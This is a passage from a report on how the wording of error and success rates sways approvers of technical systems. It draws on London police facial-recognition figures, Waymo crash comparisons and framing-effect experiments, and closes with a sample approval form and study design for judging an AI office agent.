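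The police have used the smaller figure in public while expanding the programme. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the force's annual report of October 2025 gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, and that the force said it would increase deployments each week. After the force won a court case over its use of the cameras, its commissioner cited three million faces and 12 false alerts in a year as evidence of accuracy (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). In June 2026, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* reported plans for fixed cameras in the West End, after a six-month pilot in Croydon in which 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests.

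The choice of denominator matters less than it did, because both rates are now low. SW Londoner reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, a drop of 99.36%. The 2020 figure matches the eight alerts at Oxford Circus, so it is very uncertain, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

Critics now use other measures. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, which is a criticism of whom the police put on the watchlist rather than of accuracy. The BBC also reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved black people. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who could have triggered a false alert were black. Eight or more out of ten would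 happen by chance about 5% of the time if the share were half, but less than once in 10,000 times if it were a fifth.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes involving | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Percentage reduction | Crashes avoided so far |
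|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 841 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 55 |

The largest percentage reduction is for the outcome with the smallest absolute difference in rates, as is usual with rare outcomes. A car driven 10,000 miles a year for 50 years would have about a 10% chance of being in a crash with a serious injury or death at the human rate, and about a 0.6% chance at Waymo's. Waymo also expresses the difference in crashes per week. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that, at 4 million miles a week, there is one fewer serious crash every eight days and 13 fewer crashes a week that cause any injury.

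The 95% reduction is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles but only about two in Atlanta, where they would have had none about 15% of the time by luck. Waymo's charts include confidence intervals, but someone who quotes "100%" can easily leave them out.

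Percentages also exaggerate the difference between Waymo's crash rates in different cities. Its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but the reductions relative to human drivers are 90% and 71%. San Francisco has the larger reduction despite its higher crash rate because human drivers there crash more than three times as often as those in Phoenix.

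Waymo does not report miles per crash, which can be misleading. It cites an example from a checklist for studies of this kind. In the example, one system goes a million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for humans, and another goes 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both systems go 250,000 more miles between crashes than humans do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

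#### The human comparator

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that this average also includes very old cars without modern safety features. In reply, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be closer to the "careful and competent" standard in British law, but it is harder to make because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. They would need an injury crash rate about 82% below the average to match Waymo's.

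The injury benchmark also depends on an estimate. American regulators believe that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every injury crash and human drivers don't. But on this measure, the cars meet the standard set by Chinese and Korean survey respondents, four to five times as safe as human drivers, only if the correction is included.

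#### Independent results and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, ran its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. These figures include every crash serious enough that a reasonable person would report it to the police, even if it only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure of 82%. An approver who compared the 68% with Waymo's 82% without knowing that they count different crashes might suspect the company of exaggerating.

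The definition of a crash made a large difference. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, and IIHS judged that a human driver would have reported only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, which companies are not required to do, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of its competitors.

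TechSpot points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, and that nearly half of its miles were driven without passengers. Slow streets may well make its crashes less severe. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but this can't remove every difference between the roads. The empty cars matter less, because even if they had never been in an injury crash, the rate for cars with passengers would be at most about 1.3 per million miles, still 64% below the human rate. Waymo also says that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

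#### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. With four deaths, it would need about 760 million miles, even though its observed rate would be less than half the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take more than two years to reach 760 million miles. These distances are a rough guide because the national rate includes motorways and country roads.

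Waymo combines deaths and serious injuries in one figure, so a system that turned injuries into deaths wouldn't look safer. As indirect evidence, Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An approver can treat this as promising, but a simulation by the developer can't replace a record of real deaths.

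### Whether the wording changed any decision

None of these histories includes an approver who changed her mind after seeing a figure in a different form. The police and their critics may each have decided first and then picked the figure that suited their view.

The systems themselves also changed. London's police expanded their programme while quoting false alerts as a share of faces, but over the same years the share of alerts that were false fell from more than half to about one in 180. An approver who looked only at the second, less flattering rate could easily have approved the expansion too. Even the least flattering figure available did not prevent the cameras' use. They were operating at Oxford Circus the year after newspapers could quote "81 per cent inaccurate" and the Essex researchers had urged the police to stop.

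Approvers may not have seen Waymo's percentages before the cars went into service. The company uses a separate safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough, and uses the crash comparisons afterwards to check whether that process worked. The figures its approvers see could be worded quite differently.

Hindsight affects which cases people study, too. The Shuttle managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 became famous because a Shuttle was lost and a commission then had the power to question the people behind it. Organisations with equally careless figures and better luck are rarely investigated in this way, so famous accidents can't show how often a reassuring number leads to a bad approval.

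## Tested ways to reduce framing effects

An organisation can try to reduce the effect of a supplier's wording on its approvers by changing what they see or do before they decide. Researchers have tested several such remedies, mostly on students and members of the public. The most promising result comes from a single small trial in which police officers made something close to an approval decision.

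### Charts that show every case

In *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013) asked 60 senior police officers, with an average of 16 years' experience, whether they would recommend an invented counterterrorism technique to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The officers answered twice, a week apart. Half read numbers, which were worded on one occasion as the technique correctly identifying 91 in 100 known suspects who carried out an attack, and on the other as it failing to identify 9 in 100. The other half saw an icon array, a grid of circles in which one colour stood for the suspects the technique identified and another for those it missed. The researchers attributed the first results to Canada and the second to the United States, so the officers had no obvious reason to repeat their first answer.

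| | Numbers | Icon array |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wording on recommendations, in standard deviations | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Officers who made the same recommendation both times | 43% | 90% |
| Officers who gave the same accuracy rating both times | 37% | 90% |
| Average confidence in the recommendation, out of 7 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Officers who read numbers were much more likely to recommend the technique when the wording was positive. Among those who saw the chart, the wording made no significant difference. Each group had only about 30 officers, so the true gain in consistency could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 67 percentage points.

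Consistent decisions aren't necessarily good ones, though. Neither version included how often the technique flagged suspects who were not planning an attack. A technique that flagged everybody would identify 100 in 100 attackers, and an icon array of the attackers alone would make it look perfect. The officers who saw the chart were more confident, although they didn't have the false-alarm rate either.

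A chart also has to include the cases that went well. In *Probability size matters* (Okan, Stone and colleagues, 2020), Americans recruited online saw charts of the risk of catching an invented disease. Some charts had icons only for the people who would fall ill, while others had icons for everyone at risk. In the first experiment (1,810 people), the average perceived risk was 3.8 out of 7 with the partial chart and 2.9 with the full one. In the second (1,931 people), those who saw the full chart estimated the size of the risks slightly more accurately.

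The partial chart also made people keener on protection, such as a vaccine, but only at risks below 10% in the first experiment and below 20% in the second. The smallest risk in the second experiment was 0.5%, the same as the office agent's error rate, so the choice of chart could well affect its approver's decision. A full chart for the new agent would have 1,000 icons with five marked as failures, and the old agent's would have ten marked. The charts would show that both agents rarely fail, but the approver could easily overlook that the new one fails half as often, so she needs the numbers as well.

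### Showing both rates

The icon array may have helped the police officers simply because it always showed both successes and failures. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami checked this in a pilot study with 64 students. Among the students who read both numbers, those who read the positive one first rated the technique's accuracy 3.40 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for those who read the negative one first. The icon array produced no such difference. Stating both numbers in a sentence therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral judgment, because readers may give more weight to whichever comes first.

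People shown both figures can also be swayed more by the positive one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who read either survival rates alone or both survival and mortality rates were more inclined to choose surgery than those who read only mortality rates. If approvers react similarly, adding a success rate to an error rate might make them as favourable as the success rate alone would.

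*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* recommends stating the number of deaths first, then giving the matching number of survivors once, such as 2 in 1,000 people dying and 998 surviving. Participants preferred seeing the number of survivors, but may have understood it less well. Readers don't necessarily like statements that combine both framings. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that no focus group had a majority in favour of them, though the groups were small and discussed alternative wordings of only one statement.

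Requiring every supplier to report both the success rate and the failure rate, in a fixed order, is still worthwhile. Any remaining framing effect would then be similar for all the systems an approver considers, and no supplier could gain an advantage by choosing the wording.

### Frequencies and common denominators

McCloy and colleagues found that frequencies, such as 5 in 1,000, did not reliably improve estimates of cumulative risk, though guides to risk communication often recommend them instead of percentages.

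Frequencies may not reduce framing effects either. One experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* used four descriptions of medicines. In three of them, people thought side effects were more likely when they read frequencies instead of percentages. Negative wording also made side effects seem more likely in three of the four. The researchers expected the format to change the effect of the wording, but found no significant evidence that it did. Switching to frequencies could therefore make an approver more worried about every agent without making her less sensitive to the supplier's wording.

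The type of frequency matters more. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 161 articles on how people react to single health risks. They found strong evidence that a risk seems larger as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100" or 10%, and that percentages and rates per 100 or 1,000 leave similar impressions. Participants in the COVID-19 study also thought a risk was highest when it was written as "1 in X", but they thought it was lower as a percentage than as a rate per 100 or 1,000.

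An approver would probably find "one task in 200 fails" more worrying than "5 tasks in 1,000 fail". A supplier could exploit this by describing its own agent's failure rate as "5 in 1,000" and a rival's as "1 in 100". Requiring the same denominator for both agents prevents this. If the rates are given as 5 and 10 failures per 1,000 tasks, the approver also doesn't have to remember that 1 in 200 is a smaller risk than 1 in 100.

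### Rates for systems that raise warnings

A single error rate is less useful for AI systems that warn people about a problem. Suppose the office agent also flags suspicious invoices, and it catches 95% of the fraudulent ones and correctly clears 95% of the genuine ones. If 1% of invoices are fraudulent, it will flag 95 fraudulent invoices and 495 genuine ones out of every 10,000. Only 16% of its warnings will be right, although its supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

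Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which rates help people use an automated threat detector. In a simulation, sixty university students kept a drifting circle on target while the detector looked for threats in drone photos. They could check the photos themselves, but had to neglect the circle to do so. One group learned the predictive values, meaning how often the detector was right when it raised an alarm and when it stayed silent. Another learned the overall success rate. The third learned how often the detector caught real threats and how often it correctly stayed silent when there was no threat.

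| What students learned | Trusted the detector's silence without checking | Average score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% (less reliable detector), 91% (more reliable) | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Overall success rate | 47%, 80% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Rates for real threats and for safe photos | 38%, 60% | 9.9, 11.4 |

When the detector was silent, it was right 92% or 97% of the time, so students who learned the predictive values came closest to trusting its silence the right amount. Those students and the group given the overall rate also scored significantly higher than the third group. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the detector, which is another reason not to judge a remedy by trust ratings alone.

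The students in the third group couldn't work out the predictive values because Du and colleagues didn't tell them how common threats were. Even with all the information they need, most people get this calculation wrong. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36% answered correctly when given counts of people, compared with 22% when given odds and likelihood ratios. Counts helped, but a supplier should still do the calculation for the approver.

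It should also use the approver's own numbers. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, just 2% of the same agent's warnings will be right. A supplier that tested its agent where fraud was common could quote a much higher predictive value without misreporting anything.

### Comparisons with familiar things

A supplier could try to explain a 75% accuracy rate by comparing it to a weather forecast. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people who decided whether to grant loans. Each person made a decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and decided again. Some received no accuracy figure, some read that the system was 75% accurate, and others also read that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 or the punctuality of French trains.

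People who knew the comparison well found it more useful and felt that they understood the system better. But neither the accuracy figure nor the comparison significantly changed how much people relied on the system. People made the right decision 48% of the time when they read a comparison, 55% when they read only the figure, and 54% when they read no figure. The system was right in seven cases out of ten, so each group would have done better by always following it. A second study with 248 people also found that comparisons did not lead to appropriate reliance.

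He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own ability to judge loans. If so, a better explanation of the system's accuracy couldn't have solved the problem. An approver who understands a 0.5% error rate might make a similar mistake by assuming that her clerks make fewer errors. Comparisons can also bring in irrelevant opinions or refer to things people haven't experienced. Some participants distrusted weather forecasts, and others had never taken a French train.

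### Reasons, training and responsibility

Another approach is to change how people think about the decision. Almashat, Ayotte and Edelstein (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, had students list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing one. According to Garcia-Retamero and Dhami, this eliminated the framing effect in the experiment, which involved 102 students and three medical scenarios. They also cite experiments in which people gave reasons for their choice or described the problem to someone else first, and one in which explaining how the two wordings were connected eliminated the effect.

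These remedies take little effort, and an approval form can include a box for reasons. But most of the participants were students, who had no stake in the outcome. An approver who has already decided to sign may fill the box with whatever supports her decision. Asking for the disadvantages first might help, though that is a guess.

Training may also help. Borracci, Arribalzaga and colleagues taught 95 medical students and 100 hospital residents about effect sizes, probability and sampling, and the framing effect was smaller afterward (*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*).

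Skill with numbers isn't enough by itself to prevent framing effects, though. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues found framing effects even among certified public accountants, who work with numbers for a living. Experience may even strengthen these effects. The magazine The Psychologist describes a study in which the wording of problems about risks to human lives swayed American intelligence officers more than students, and the officers were more confident in their choices. Both studies concerned choices between sure outcomes and gambles, so their findings may not apply to a single error rate.

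There is little evidence that making people accountable reduces framing effects. In the deployer study by Hunsicker and colleagues, the effect of sole responsibility was not robust. Even a robust effect would show only that responsible people prefer accuracy, not that the wording influences them less. Hunsicker and colleagues cite other work in which accountability made people gather and process information more thoroughly, but approvers who sign for a system are already accountable, so any benefit may already be present.

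### Remedies that rest on argument

One sensible remedy that has not been tested directly is to set the acceptance threshold before anyone sees the test results. An approver who has already written down that she will accept at most 500 failures a year has less room to react to the word "error" later. But the wording could affect the threshold itself, since she might name a different limit if asked for a minimum success rate. She may also choose a bad threshold, or quietly relax it when a product she likes just misses it.

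Another method is to state the expected number of failures at the planned volume, which is 365 a year for the office agent. The flood experiments suggest that giving a figure for a longer period can change decisions, but they don't suggest that it improves them. The approver should therefore see the yearly benefit as well.

### An approval form for the office agent

Suppose the new office agent has been tested on 10,000 tasks like the office's own. The form below combines the remedies and labels each line with the evidence that it reduces framing effects or helps people use the figures.

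| Line | Entry for the office agent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, fixed before the test | At most 500 wrong tasks and 10 payments to the wrong supplier a year | Argument |
| What counts as a failure | A task done wrongly; tasks handed back to a clerk count separately | Argument |
| Test result, failures first | Of every 1,000 tasks, 5 wrong, 20 handed back and 975 right | Trials of showing both sides, with mixed results |
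| Old agent, same denominator | 10 wrong in every 1,000 tasks | Strong evidence from the public that "1 in X" makes risks seem larger |
| Chart | 1,000 icons for each agent, showing every task | One trial with police officers and two large online experiments |
| Expected failures in a year | About 365 (range 270 to 480), compared with 730 for the old agent | Argument |
| Expected benefit in a year | About 2,400 hours saved, minus 120 hours spent fixing failures | Argument |
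| Payments to the wrong supplier | None in the test, but up to 22 a year remain possible | Argument |
| Fraud warnings | Of every 100 invoices flagged, about 16 are fraudulent | One trial with students |
| Reasons | Disadvantages and advantages, written before the decision | Trials, mostly with students |
| Decision and signature | Approve or refuse | No reliable evidence on framing; records who accepted the risk |

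The ranges allow for chance, assuming failures are independent. The agent meets the first limit, because even the upper estimate of 480 wrong tasks a year is below 500. The test is too small to show that the agent meets the second, which would take about 22,000 tasks without a wrong payment. The approver could ask for a longer test, or approve the agent on condition that a clerk checks every payment. A supplier's claim of "99.5% success" or "0.5% errors" would have hidden this problem.

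Nobody has tested the whole form, and remedies that work separately may not work together. The COVID-19 researchers warn that too many numbers can overwhelm readers. An office could move the test details to an appendix and, if its agent doesn't raise warnings, leave out the fraud line.

### How an organisation could test its own approvers

An organisation can test whether wording affects its approvers with an experiment. It would prepare two versions of a dossier about an AI system, identical except that one reports a 99.5% success rate and the other a 0.5% error rate. Both versions must count every task as either a success or an error so that the figures are equivalent. The organisation would then randomly assign each approver to one version and ask them to approve or refuse the system. Approvers should decide alone, because discussion would expose them to both wordings.

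The system should be a borderline case. If everyone would approve it after reading either version, the experiment can't detect an effect that might matter for a weaker system.

The number of approvers needed depends on the size of the effect. For approval rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally good wordings would find a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80%. For a rise in approval from 50% to 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 people per group and 334 in total.

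| Approval rates with the two wordings | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 |
| 50% and 65% | 167 |
| 50% and 41% | 477 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 |

The last two rows use the shifts calculated earlier from the effect of accuracy wording on trust. If the true effect is that small, few organisations have enough approvers to detect it from one decision each.

A committee of 12 could instead each judge the same 28 cases, which gives 336 decisions. For every case, six members would read the success rate and the other six the error rate, with the groups changing between cases so that each member reads 14 of each. This design accounts for some members being stricter than others. But the analysis must also account for repeated answers from each member, because 336 decisions by 12 people are not equivalent to one decision each by 336 people. If members differ widely in how they react to wording,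 the result will describe this committee better than approvers in general.

A member who reads about success rates in one dossier and error rates in the next may also guess what the organisation is testing and try to be consistent. The organisation can make this less likely by spreading the cases over several weeks and varying the products, numbers and other details. The police trial's week-long gap and change of country are a useful model. At the end, the organisation should ask members what they thought the test was about and check whether those who guessed correctly responded differently.

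Testing a remedy takes even more people, because an organisation has to compare the gap with and without it. Showing that the approval form completely removes a 15-point gap would require four groups of about 340 people each if everyone makes one decision. Several organisations could pool their approvers and use the same dossiers, which would also show whether the remedy works outside a single committee.
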